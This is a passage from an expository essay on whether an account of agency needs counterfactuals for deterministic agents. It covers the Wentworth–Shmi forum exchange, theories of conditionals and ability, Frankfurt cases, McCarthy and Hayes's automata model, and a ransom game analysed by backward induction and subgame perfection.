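# Whether an account of agency can do without counterfactuals when agents are deterministic physical systems

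## The argument from deterministic agents, and the terms it uses

In decision theory and game theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on what it wants and believes, such as a person, a firm, or a chess program. Both theories explain an agent's choice by saying that the other things it could have done would have turned out worse. This explanation uses counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something false had been true. Counterfactuals seem hard to fit into physics when the agent is a deterministic physical system, meaning that an earlier state of the world and the laws of nature together fix everything it does. Such an agent was always going to act as it did, and the alternatives never happen. Can a theory that explains agents in physical terms drop counterfactuals, or does it have to include them? Philosophers faced this question in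 the debate over free will, and game theorists faced it again when they tried to justify predictions about moves that nobody makes.

A short, blunt version of the dispute appears in the comments on *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, a post by John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2019) on the online forum LessWrong, dated 17 December 2019. Wentworth had asked whether causal claims, such as an engineer's claims about a circuit, describe the world itself or only our picture of it. A commenter called Shmi objected to the whole approach: "Don't. Use. Counterfactuals. Period." Shmi wrote that counterfactuals are about changing a past that nobody can change, while a person making a decision wants to affect the future. Shmi therefore proposed asking what the system will do, in a similar setup, if I do X, instead of what it would do if we did X. Since nobody knows the answer yet and I might actually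 do X, the new question involves only "possible factuals".

Wentworth replied that this was "not an option". He wanted foundations for a reductive version of game theory, and game theory depends on what players expect at points that play never reaches. A theorist might avoid counterfactual questions, but the agents in the theorist's models could not. His example was a kidnapper who takes a child and threatens to shoot unless the parents pay a ransom. The parents are going to pay, but to decide that, they need beliefs about what happens if they don't. Shmi saw nothing counterfactual here, only two possible futures. Wentworth answered that the parents and the kidnapper are made of atoms and, for the purposes of the theory, are deterministic. Each will take only one of the "possible" actions, so the others are counterfactual. Shmi thought this was a private definition of the word and objected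 that "future possibilities are never counterfactual."

### The argument in steps

Neither of them numbered the steps, but Wentworth's side of the exchange runs roughly like this:

1. An agent is a physical system, and an earlier state of the world together with the laws of nature fixes each of its actions. Whenever it chooses, it takes exactly one action, and no other was going to happen.
2. Game theory explains that action by what would have followed from the actions the agent does not take, including what other players would have done in reply.
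3. Those untaken actions never happen, so a statement of what would have followed from them is a counterfactual.
4. A player inside the game has to make the same comparison in order to choose.
5. A reductive account has to explain, in terms of parts that are not themselves agents, everything that the explanation of the action relies on.

It follows that a reductive account of agency needs an account of counterfactuals, and of how a lump of matter could reason with them.

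Shmi's reply disputes the claim that untaken actions are counterfactual. Another objection is that an agent may be able to arrive at good actions by habit or trial and error, without ever working out what the alternatives would bring. If so, players need not make the comparison that theorists make about them.

A reductive account explains choosing, wanting and being able to do things by physical or computational parts that do none of these. It does not deny that people choose, want and are able to do things. We may speak of a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees, for example, but a sensor, a comparison with the target and a valve on the burner explain all that it does, and none of those parts wants anything. Nobody has such a list of parts for the parents and the kidnapper. Wentworth demands that the list, when somebody writes it, include whatever serves as the counterfactual "if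 we refuse, he would shoot".

Determinism is easily confused with two other ideas, so it needs a careful definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls a world deterministic if its state at one time settles, by natural law, how things go from then on. That is, a full description of the earlier state, plus the laws, logically implies the later state. The relation holds between states of the whole world. The state of the world in 1900, plus the laws, implies that a man called Ted walks to his fridge for a beer on a particular Saturday, but only by implying everything else about that Saturday.

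Fatalism is a different doctrine, on which certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. Determinism does not imply that the parents will pay whatever they think about it. Their thinking is one of the physical processes that bring about the payment, so an explanation of the payment has to include it. Determinism also differs from predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites mathematical work according to which no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future. A deterministic agent can have no idea what it is about to do, so determinism does not by itself remove the ignorance on which Shmi's "possible futures" depend.

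Nobody has settled whether physics is deterministic, and Wentworth claimed it only "for our purposes". Another commenter, Pattern, wondered whether a quantum random number generator would help. It helps in one respect, since if the device shows 1, there is a reasonable sense in which it could have shown 0. But the parents aren't using a quantum device to decide. Even if they were, they would still do only one thing, and the explanation of why it was wise would still refer to the option they didn't take.

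The argument can start without any physics. Selten and Leopold (1982), in *Subjunctive Conditionals in Decision and Game Theory*, pointed out that checking whether a course of action is optimal often requires looking at what would happen if somebody did something non-optimal. A rational decision maker won't do anything non-optimal, so the check involves counterfactuals. Rationality here plays the role that the laws of nature play in Wentworth's version. It rules out every action but the best one, and applying the theory then involves considering the actions ruled out. Determinism adds a reason to worry about these counterfactuals, because it casts doubt on whether the ruled-out actions were ever literally possible.

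### Three kinds of "if"

Whether Shmi or Wentworth is right depends on what sort of conditional a deciding agent uses, and English blurs the sorts together. Philosophers usually separate them with a pair of sentences about the assassination of John F. Kennedy:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

The first is an indicative conditional. Anyone who knows that somebody killed Kennedy should accept it, however sure they are that it was Oswald. The second is a counterfactual, and accepting it means believing in something like a second gunman who stood ready. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) puts the contrast in its 2025 revision, the first is true and the second, as far as we know, false. (The philosopher David Lewis credited the pair to Ernest Adams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia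 of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Adams's own sentences of 1970 were about whether Kennedy would be alive today, and he claimed only that a speaker could be justified in one and not in the other.)

Logic textbooks use a third and much weaker conditional, the material conditional. *On Stalnaker's Indicative Conditionals* defines "if p then q", read this way, as true at a world just when p is false there or q is true there. Given that Oswald did kill Kennedy, "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, nobody did" and "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, Martians did" are both true on this reading. Some philosophers hold that the ordinary indicative conditional is just the material conditional. But the material conditional is useless for comparing actions, because "if the agent does this, that happens" is true of every action the agent doesn't take, whatever the outcome named. If the parents pay,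 then "if the parents refuse, the kidnapper shoots" is materially true, and so is "if the parents refuse, the kidnapper apologises and drives the child home".

We therefore need a rule that makes some counterfactuals true and others false, and it is hard to say which facts the rule should hold fixed. Take a match that nobody strikes. If I had struck it, it would have lit, provided that we hold fixed the oxygen and the dry match head. But we can't hold all the other facts fixed, because one of them is that the match didn't light. The philosopher Nelson Goodman saw in 1947 that the natural solution explains one counterfactual by means of another, because it holds fixed the facts that would still have been true if I had struck the match.

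The best-known answer comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. In Stalnaker's 1968 version, which Zucchi quotes in *Language and logic*, we consider a possible world (a complete way things might have been) in which p is true and which otherwise differs minimally from the actual one. "If p were so, q would be" is true just in case q is true in that world. Lewis instead ordered worlds by their similarity to ours. On his rule, the counterfactual is true if some world with both p and q is closer to ours than any world with p and without q, or, trivially, if p is true in no world in the relevant range. When there is always a closest set of worlds where p is true, the counterfactual is true just in case q is true in every world in that set.

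The two versions differ when worlds tie for most similar to ours. Suppose that if the parents refused, a kidnapper would toss a coin to decide whether to shoot, and that the world where it lands heads is as similar to ours as the world where it lands tails. On Lewis's rule, neither "he would shoot" nor "he would release the child" is true. Stalnaker's 1968 rule requires a single closest world, so one of the two statements must be true.

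Both versions let a counterfactual change its truth value as the "if" part grows. It may be true that if the parents refused he would shoot, and false that if they refused with the police already at the door he would shoot, because the closest worlds in which they refuse have no police in them. That seems right. The weak point is the word "similar", because which worlds count as most similar depends on what we hold fixed. In an example from W. V. Quine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, Julius Caesar commands in the Korean War. He would have used the atom bomb if we hold his ruthlessness fixed, or catapults if we hold his weapons fixed. Determinism makes the choice of what to hold fixed much less comfortable. If the past and the laws together imply that the parents pay, then any world in which they refuse must differ from ours in its past, its laws or both.

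### Is an unknown future counterfactual?

More exactly, Shmi's reply is that while the parents are deciding, they do not know whether they will refuse. They can therefore weigh the indicative conditional "If we refuse, he will shoot" without supposing anything they know to be false.

This view has some support outside the thread. On his blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2019), the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes claims about the effects of interventions from counterfactuals. An experimenter can define an intervention and test its effect in a randomized trial without appealing to other worlds. Interventions can also be phrased as counterfactuals, which in Pearl's view has misled people into thinking that they must be. On the same blog, Patrik Hoyer of the University of Helsinki raised much the same doubt as Shmi. He asked why we would ever need the answer to a counterfactual,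 since we want to know what will probably happen if we act in a certain way in a certain context. Wentworth describes counterfactuals as questions about what a system would do "if we did X". Under Pearl's distinction, those are questions about interventions, so part of the disagreement is over what to call a counterfactual.

Shmi's evidence for the meaning of "counterfactual" is weak. Shmi quotes the opening of the original text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), which describes counterfactual modality as concerning "what is not, but could or would have been". A few lines later, that text gives the example "What if I were to put that box over here", which is about the future. It also notes that sentences philosophers call counterfactuals need not have false antecedents, and that philosophers dispute how to classify future-directed conditionals. The narrow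 sense, in which the antecedent is false, is the useful one here because that is the sense in which an untaken action raises a problem. In that sense, "the parents refuse" is already false the night before they pay, whether or not anyone can tell. Shmi classifies conditionals by what the speaker knows rather than, as Wentworth does, by what will in fact happen.

The Kennedy sentences show that we can accept an indicative conditional and reject the matching counterfactual, so it matters which of them an agent relies on. An indicative also sounds strange once the speaker has ruled out its antecedent. "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced" is odd, while "if Bob had danced, Leland would have danced" is fine. Similarly, parents who have decided to pay can no longer comfortably say "if we refuse, he will shoot", yet that thought, in some form, is still their reason for paying. Robert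 Stalnaker, in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), considers this quite ordinary, since deliberation covers situations that the agent knows will never come about, and counterfactual possibilities are implicit in the alternative branches of every game tree.

The same problem can arise for computer programs. In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, Halpern and Moses (2003) wrote a protocol for an agent that should stop sending messages once it knows that stopping will do no harm. To work that out, the agent has to reason about runs of the system that may be inconsistent with the protocol it is following. They found that attempts to express this without counterfactuals gave rather counterintuitive results. An agent with a fixed program can't always treat an alternative action as a possible future, because its program may rule that action out.

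Shmi's answer to cases like these was to ask about similar setups in the future. Another commenter, TAG, made what is probably the best point in the thread, which was that asking about future setups and asking about counterfactuals are the same method. In both, a model takes the input "the parents refuse" and computes a result, and the computation is the same whether that input is in the future, in the past or never occurs. TAG concluded that the objection was really about metaphysics. Shmi granted that the two can be identical, but still objected to questions like what would have happened if Martin Luther King had died when he was stabbed in 1958. Shmi's reply therefore works for an agent that is undecided, but much less well for an agent that already knows what it will do or a theorist who already knows the outcome.

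### A ransom game

Wentworth's example has a published precedent in Reinhard Selten's *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976), which analyses a game between a kidnapper and a hostage's family. According to *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017), the kidnapper decides whether to carry out the kidnapping and demands a ransom D, and the family offers an amount C up to D. The kidnapper then kills the hostage non-rationally with probability a(1 − C/D), where a is a constant between 0 and 1, so this risk rises as the offer falls and is zero if the family offers the full ransom. Otherwise he chooses rationally between releasing and executing the hostage. Afterwards the police catch him with a fixed probability.

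A much smaller game is enough to show the issue. A kidnapper first chooses whether to stay home or kidnap a child. If he kidnaps the child, the parents choose whether to pay or refuse. If they refuse, he chooses whether to release the child or shoot. The payoffs measure how good each ending is for each side. The game has two versions.

| How the game goes | Kidnapper | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| He stays home | 0 | 0 |
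| He kidnaps, they pay | 5 | −5 |
| He kidnaps, they refuse, he releases the child | −2 | −1 |
| He kidnaps, they refuse, he shoots (first version) | −10 | −100 |
| He kidnaps, they refuse, he shoots (second version) | −1 | −100 |

In game theory, a strategy is a rule that gives a player's move at every point where that player might have to move. The kidnapper has two such points, so he has four strategies. One is "stay home, and shoot if they refuse", which includes a reply to a refusal that can't happen if he stays home. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own. Because strategies cover every point of the tree, an equilibrium includes unreached moves, which are never made in actual play. If the parents pay, the kidnapper's choice between releasing and shooting is one of these.

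The two versions differ only in the kidnapper's payoff from shooting. He doesn't receive that payoff if he stays home or if the parents pay. If game theory still predicts different behaviour in the two versions, then its explanation of what happens depends on something that never happens.

### Three questions

The thread conflates three questions that can have different answers. One is whether the agent must represent actions it does not take. This question is about what happens in the parents' heads, and answering yes would not require any unusual physics. When a chess program examines a line and rejects it, the move is never played, but the examination is still a physical event in the machine. The answer could also be no, at least for simple agents, since a thermostat keeps a room warm without representing what would happen if it didn't.

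Another question is whether the theorist must use counterfactuals to describe the agent, whatever the agent itself represents. A theorist explaining why a device is a thermostat, and not a heater with a jammed switch whose output happened to suit the weather, will be tempted to say what it would have done had the room been colder.

The last question is whether anything in the world makes such statements true. Stalnaker (1968) saw that many counterfactuals seem to be empirical claims about unrealized possibilities, yet an investigator can gather evidence only in the actual world. Wentworth had written that his counterfactuals were properties of the territory because we can change the circuit and see what happens. In the 2019 thread, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that unless we actually change it, that "can" rests counterfactuals on more counterfactuals. Wentworth conceded that counterfactuals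 belong in the map, but added that a map has to match the territory to be useful, so we can't make up counterfactuals any more than we can make up probabilities. He did not say what a counterfactual about an action that never occurs has to match.

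## Saying what a deterministic agent can do, 1912 to 2009

A theorist who lists "refuse" among the parents' moves in the ransom game implies that they could refuse. If an earlier state of the world determined that they would pay, it is not obvious what "could" means. G. E. Moore gave the best-known answer in *Ethics* (1912). He needed one because his moral theory, like game theory, compares an action with the alternatives. An action is right, on his theory, only if its consequences are at least as good as those of anything else the agent could have done.

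Moore began with how we talk about things that never happened. He could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five, though he did neither. A cat that stays on the ground all afternoon could have climbed a tree, but a dog could not. These differences are real, so in an ordinary sense of "could", some things that didn't happen could have happened, even if everything has a cause. Moore suggested that "I could have" is often short for "I should have, if I had chosen". The parents could have refused, because they would have kept their money if they had chosen to refuse. They could not have flown to the child's rescue by flapping their arms, whatever they chose. Both claims are compatible with determinism. Moore thought it unquestionable that we would often have acted differently if we had chosen differently, even if we never could have chosen differently.

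This definition, which philosophers call the conditional analysis of ability, reduces "could" to "would", so it still relies on a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities puts it in the possible-worlds terms of Stalnaker and Lewis, where an agent can do something if and only if she does it in the world most like ours in which she tries to. The definition therefore inherits the disputes over which worlds count as most similar. The variant "she could, if she tried" is worse, since it uses the word it was meant to explain, and an older edition of the entry, *Abilities*, cites J. L. Austin's reasons for doubting that it is a genuine conditional.

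### The agent who could not have chosen

In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Chisholm (1964) imagined a murderer whose beliefs and desires caused him to fire. It may be true that if he had chosen not to fire, he would not have fired. But if he could not have chosen that, he could not have done anything except shoot, even though the conditional is still true. To get from "he would have, if he had chosen" to "he could have", we need the extra premise that he could have chosen, which contains the word "could" that we were trying to define.

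Moore anticipated the objection and gave two replies. The first was that "he could have chosen" means "he would have chosen, if he had chosen to make that choice", which raises the same question again. The second was that a different choice was possible in the sense that nobody could know for certain beforehand that the man would not make it. This is very close to what Shmi said in 2019, and it is true of deterministic agents. But not knowing what someone will do doesn't show that he is able to do otherwise. A prisoner who hasn't tried his locked cell door doesn't know that he will stay inside, but he still can't leave. Moore ended the chapter unsure whether his replies were enough.

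Chisholm's murderer is a counterexample only for people who think that determinism, or something like it, can stop a man from choosing. Keith Lehrer's 1968 case, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doesn't need that assumption. A man is offered a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls, but he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would have taken one if he had chosen to, yet he is unable to touch one. The conditional analysis wrongly implies that he could have taken one. It can also wrongly imply that someone lacks an ability. A good golfer may try to sink an easy putt and miss, but we would normally say that she had the ability to sink it.

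Several philosophers, among them Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, replied in the 2000s that the fault lies with conditionals in general. A crystal glass is fragile, meaning that it is disposed to break when struck. A glass stuffed with packaging is still fragile, but it would not break if struck. So "it would break if struck" is a bad definition of fragility, though nobody concludes that fragility is mysterious. Fara therefore defined an ability as a disposition. On his account, an agent is able to do something in given circumstances if she is disposed to do it when she tries in those circumstances. A golfer who misses a putt may still have been able to hole it, just as the packed glass is still fragile.

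The candy case is harder, because the person with the aversion may well be disposed to take a red ball when she tries to, but the aversion prevents her from trying. Fara thinks his account can deal with this, and Randolph Clarke doubts it. Clarke also objects that if something would stop me whenever I tried to act, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then in an ordinary sense I am unable to act, whatever dispositions I have. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, likewise conclude that the new view inherits some of the old one's problems. Appealing to dispositions may not remove the need for counterfactuals. A glass on the shelf seems to have its fragility now, but it may never break, and Smith and Vihvelin still give conditionals a central part in explaining what dispositions are.

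### Responsibility without alternatives

Moore, Chisholm and Lehrer all assumed that it matters whether the agent could have done otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that this does not matter for moral responsibility. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something, such as shooting someone, and is ready to take control of Jones if it becomes clear that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to shoot for reasons of his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided shooting, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

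Critics have asked how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes determinism, at least locally, and Chisholm would deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones might still have decided otherwise. Only the first case applies to a deterministic agent, so the example is unlikely to persuade anyone who already thinks determinism rules out responsibility, though it is quite strong for everyone else.

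Frankfurt's argument is much less help to an account of agency without counterfactuals. He removed the ability to do otherwise from the conditions for blaming Jones, but not from the explanation of why Jones, weighing things up, preferred shooting to not shooting. Later accounts of responsibility that accept Frankfurt's conclusion have also had to say what makes Jones different from a man in a seizure. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered in 1998 that Jones acts from a mechanism of his own that responds to reasons. Roughly, the mechanism would recognise a sensible range of reasons for not shooting, and in at least some case where there was good enough reason not to shoot, it would lead him not to. To apply this test, we have to imagine the same mechanism at work with Black out of the way, because a different mechanism would be operating if Black stepped in. The account therefore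 still depends on a counterfactual about what the mechanism would do, and on a decision about what to hold fixed.

Carolina Sartorio has tried to avoid this by looking only at the actual causes of the act and counting absences among them. For example, Jones fired partly because no child was in the way. That describes what actually happened, but it is hard to see why the absence of a child is a cause and the absence of an elephant is not, unless it is because Jones would have held his fire for a child.

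### Cutting the wires

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same year as Frankfurt's paper, the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) needed a definition of "can" because they wanted to build a program that decides what to do by evaluating the results of the different things it can do. The program had to represent these alternatives as open to it while also representing itself as deterministic.

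They modelled the world as a set of automata joined by signal lines. An automaton is a device that is always in some definite state. At each tick of the clock, its present state and the signals arriving from the others determine its next state, and its present state determines the signals it sends. To find out what one automaton can do, we disconnect its output lines, put outside inputs in their place, and feed in whatever signals we like, leaving everything else as it is. The automaton can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals, starting from the present situation, leads the altered system to that result.

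Their worked example has three automata, but one stays in state 0 and sends only 0, so it can be left out. The other two, here called Sender and Receiver, both start in state 0. Sender adds 1 to its state at every tick. It sends the signal 2 while its state is 0 and the signal 1 after that. Receiver adds each signal it receives to its own state.

| Tick | Sender's state | Signal Sender sends | Receiver's state | Signal fed in after the cut | Receiver's state after the cut |
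|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Without intervention, Receiver jumps from 0 to 2 and keeps climbing, so it is never in state 1. If we cut Sender's line and feed in a 1 at the start, Receiver is in state 1 a tick later. So Sender can put Receiver in state 1, though it never will. The idle third automaton can't, because anything it sends is added to the 2 that arrives from Sender at the first tick, and Receiver's state never goes down. As with Moore's cat and dog, neither automaton does the thing in question but one of them can, and here the system is certainly deterministic.

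McCarthy and Hayes replaced a question about what would have happened in one system with a question about what does happen in a second, which is well defined and could be built. They applied the method to the unstruck match as well. We imagine cutting the nerves where they leave my head, feeding in the signals for striking, and seeing whether the match lights, which depends on such things as whether it is wet. This gives a definite answer to Goodman's question about what to hold fixed. We keep the state of everything at the moment of the cut and every rule except the one that produces the agent's output.

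But nothing in the uncut system corresponds to Sender sending a 1 from state 0, because its rule in that state is to send a 2. The counterfactual describes the cut system, which is a model. Using the cut system to define what Sender "could" have done is a decision about how to use the word, and a sensible one, since the authors wanted a machine to be able to learn from thoughts like "had I done that, I would have succeeded".

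The method also avoids Chisholm's objection, since it deliberately ignores whatever determines the agent's outputs. But it makes what an agent can do depend on its place in the system and on where we cut, not on its character. If we cut a man off from the world at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut at the nerves that run to his muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle without ever having learned. McCarthy and Hayes thought that the everyday sense of "can" would usually correspond to a cut at an imagined "organ of will", which passes decisions to the rest of the brain. With the cut there, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. If we kept moving the cut inwards, he could eventually do only what he actually does, and the word "can" would be useless. They concluded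 that there is no single best notion of "can".

This seems a good diagnosis of the philosophers' cases. If we cut at the nerves to the arm, Lehrer's candy-hater can take a red ball. Her aversion counts against her ability to take one only if we cut further back, at whatever feeds into her choice. Jones can also refrain from shooting if we cut at his nerves, because Black would have worked on his brain, on the other side of the cut. People who disagree about whether Jones could have done otherwise may agree about everything that would happen in each of these cut systems.

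What an agent can do also depends on how we divide the system into parts. McCarthy and Hayes imagined two Martians watching a meeting. One sees a collection of people. The other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another, and so gets different answers about what can do what. They thought the first Martian was right because a head interacts much more closely with its own body than with other heads, as becomes obvious when the meeting ends and everyone goes home. They also argued, by counting automata, that very few large ones can be split into two parts that exchange only a few kinds of signal, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if one could be split like that in two quite different ways. They concluded that our usual division of the world into people and things very probably has an objective, preferred status, and so do the counterfactuals that go with it. They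 did not work the count out in detail. Even if it is right, it only supports treating each person as a separate unit, while the candy and Jones cases depend on how we divide a single person into parts.

### A deterministic chooser with a branching theory

McCarthy (2000) returned to the example in a paper that opens with the words "I can, but I won't". He distinguished having choices from knowing that one has them. An agent's choices are the results it can achieve, and in the most important case these depend only on its causal position in the world. East Germany, he remarked, denied its citizens choices, but not the sort of free will that some people hope to get from quantum mechanics. An agent needs more machinery to know about its choices. A chess program has many options and goes through them one at a time, but it knows little about the set as a whole, such as whether its position is cramped.

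How such a machine gets from options to an action is the subject of McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*. His example is greedy John, who has two actions available. One would leave him with two million dollars and the other with one million. John's theory of the world includes a function, Result(a, s), which gives the situation that follows if he does action a in situation s. The theory is non-deterministic, because it covers both actions without saying which will occur. McCarthy then adds a rule for choosing:

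Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

John prefers more money to less, so he takes the two million. The process is entirely deterministic, and it uses a branching theory as a tool. This is no more contradictory than a deterministic computer calculating probabilities.

For McCarthy, Result(a, s) stands for an element in some space of approximate situations that the agent uses for making decisions, not a complete state of the world. The poorer John is an entry in the richer John's calculations, and that entry is as physical as anything else in his head. This is a good explanation of how a physical system can reason with counterfactuals, but it leaves open what makes the figure of one million correct. We can test John's general beliefs about the second action on other occasions, when he or somebody else takes it, but he does not take it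 on this occasion, so there is nothing to compare the figure with.

McCarthy also did not claim that every successful agent compares consequences. A blink reflex doesn't, and he thought that almost no animal behaviour does. He proposed an experiment in which an ape pushes a prize to the left or right, and it bounces off six baffles to the ape or to a rival. The baffles can be set in 64 ways. If an ape that has practised on 32 of them gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, it is probably working out where the prize will go. Behaviour alone can't always show whether an agent compares consequences. A program that plays noughts and crosses by looking up each position in a table can make exactly the same moves as one that considers its options, but only the second has free will on McCarthy's definition. The program that uses the table never represents an action it doesn't take,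 though whoever filled in the table may have had to.

### "Could" as a label in a search

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) tries to explain why determinism seems to take our options away. He starts from a simple planning program with a starting state, a goal and a set of actions that lead from one state to another. As the program searches, it labels each state it has found a way to get to as "reachable". If a driver in San Jose knows the way to San Francisco, and the way from there to Berkeley, both cities get the label. The program has to treat its basic actions as reachable from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through.

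On Yudkowsky's account, "I could" is what it feels like to have such a label on a state. People mistake the label for a feature of the world, so when they hear that only one future is physically possible, they think somebody has taken the other options away. But "I could jump off that cliff" and "it is physically impossible that I will jump off that cliff" can both be true, because the first means that the jump is reachable if I want it and the second means that my brain will never want it. Yudkowsky accepts Chisholm's complaint that I couldn't have wanted it.

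This explains the feeling very well but keeps the conditional, because a state gets its label when some action would lead there if the program output it. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, saying that all but one of the outputs the algorithm considers are counterfactual, and that it can't determine which one is factual until it has finished running. So he agrees with Wentworth that the agent's options are counterfactual, and with Shmi that the agent doesn't know this at the time.

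The claim that the agent can't know what it will choose is a little too strong. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, a later forum post that its author no longer endorsed when publishing it, tries to prove the claim. It argues that if an algorithm had a subroutine that predicted its choice, it could run the subroutine and then do the opposite, so no such subroutine can exist. This shows that no predictor works for every algorithm, but as a commenter pointed out, we can still predict the behavior of many particular algorithms. An agent might be one of these, and that possibility causes serious problems for programs that prove theorems about themselves.

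In 2009 Anna Salamon treated the same problem as a matter of design in a series of posts on LessWrong. She described an agent that lists the actions it "could" take, estimates the payoff that "would" follow from each, and concludes that it "should" take the one with the highest payoff. People and chess programs roughly fit this description. Rivers and thermostats don't, though they also affect their surroundings. A deterministic agent makes a single sequence of physical movements, some of which we call "considering" and others "acting", so it isn't enough to say that considering options lets the agent take the best of them. Salamon asked why a machine with the "considering" movements should do better than one without them.

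Part of the answer must be that the estimates are good, because an agent of this form built around an arbitrary list of actions and made-up payoffs would be useless. So the "woulds" need some special property, and Salamon thought that nobody had said clearly what it was. Some readers answered, as Shmi did ten years later, that an undecided agent's options are not counterfactual. That is a fair reason to let the agent consider an untaken action, but it leaves open what the agent should compute. An agent with a good enough model of physics and of itself might start from "I refuse" and correctly deduce that the laws of physics have been broken. Chess programs don't have this problem, because the rules of chess determine the result of every legal move, regardless of who makes it or why.

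Salamon proposed borrowing a technique from Judea Pearl, who represents the world as a network of variables that cause one another. To find out what would follow from an action, we set one variable by hand, ignore whatever normally causes it, and compute the effects on the rest. This is much the same operation as McCarthy and Hayes's cut, and it raises the same question of where to make it. She listed three candidates: the agent's action, the physical circuitry that produces the action, and the output of the abstract computation the circuitry carries out. The choice usually makes no difference, but it can change which action comes out best when someone else has already examined the agent's circuitry and predicted what it will do.

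## Unreached moves in game theory, 1965 to 1993

Salamon's question about which "woulds" an agent should rely on is harder in a game, because what would follow from a move depends on how another player would reply. The ransom game illustrates this in two versions. Shooting would lower the kidnapper's payoff by 10 in the first, where he is reluctant, and by only 1 in the second, where he is ruthless. For each pair of strategies, the table gives the reluctant kidnapper's payoff and then the parents'.

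| Kidnapper's strategy | Parents pay | Parents refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home; release if they refuse | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Stay home; shoot if they refuse | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Kidnap; release if they refuse | 5, −5 | −2, −1 |
| Kidnap; shoot if they refuse | 5, −5 | −10, −100 |

For the ruthless kidnapper the −10 becomes −1, and nothing else changes.

To find the Nash equilibria, we check in each of the eight cells whether either side would gain by changing only its own strategy. "Kidnap, and shoot if they refuse" against "pay" is an equilibrium, because the kidnapper gets 5, the most he can get, and the parents lose 5 when refusing would lose them 100. "Kidnap, and release if they refuse" against "pay" is not, because the parents would lose only 1 by refusing. If the parents' strategy is to refuse, staying home is an equilibrium whether the kidnapper's strategy is to shoot or to release. If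 their strategy is to pay, staying home is not an equilibrium, because he would gain by kidnapping. Without randomised strategies, there are three equilibria, and the kidnapping happens in one of them.

For the reluctant kidnapper, the equilibrium in which the parents pay is peculiar because it depends on a threat he would not want to carry out. His payoff from shooting is 8 lower than his payoff from letting the child go. Game theorists call such a threat non-credible. His strategy is still a best reply, because the parents pay and he never has to shoot.

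Backward induction eliminates it by starting from the last move. If the parents refused, the reluctant kidnapper would release the child, because he gets −2 from releasing and −10 from shooting. The parents would therefore lose 1 by refusing and 5 by paying, so they would refuse. Kidnapping would then bring him −2, so he stays home. The ruthless kidnapper prefers shooting (−1) to releasing (−2), so the parents would lose 100 by refusing. They would therefore pay, so he kidnaps the child and collects 5.

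Changing one payoff therefore changes the predicted outcome from no kidnapping to a kidnapping, although nobody receives that payoff in either case. The three Nash equilibria are the same in both versions. The predictions differ only because of the requirement that the kidnapper's last move be a good one, even when play never reaches it. Wentworth was right that game theory depends on expected behaviour off the equilibrium path.

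This result is narrower than it may look. The parents pay because they believe he would shoot, and they would also pay a reluctant kidnapper if they mistook him for a ruthless one. Their beliefs are actual states of their heads, so play depends on actual beliefs and only indirectly on what he would really do. The counterfactual about him matters once we ask which beliefs the players ought to have. Backward induction assumes that they know one another's payoffs and expect everyone to act on them at every point of the tree. Whether common knowledge of rationality justifies that expectation became a long dispute in the 1990s.

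### Perfection and the trembling hand

Reinhard Selten introduced a general version of this demand in 1965, in a German paper on competing firms whose customers are slow to react to prices. A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some point onward, provided that the player about to move knows play has reached exactly that point and every later player knows play has passed through it. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The last move of the ransom game is a subgame with one player, so an equilibrium there is his best choice. Iqbal and colleagues note that theorists usually find subgame perfect equilibria by backward induction in finite games where everyone sees all the earlier moves.

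Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, conceded that his definition did not remove every difficulty about the unreached parts of a game. A small change to the ransom game shows one of them. Suppose the parents can refuse either by doing nothing or by secretly calling the police, the kidnapper can't tell which they have done, and shooting is worse for him than releasing in both cases. His threat is still empty. But because he doesn't know exactly where he is in the game when he makes his last choice, no subgame begins there, and "kidnap, and shoot if they refuse" against "pay" is now subgame perfect.

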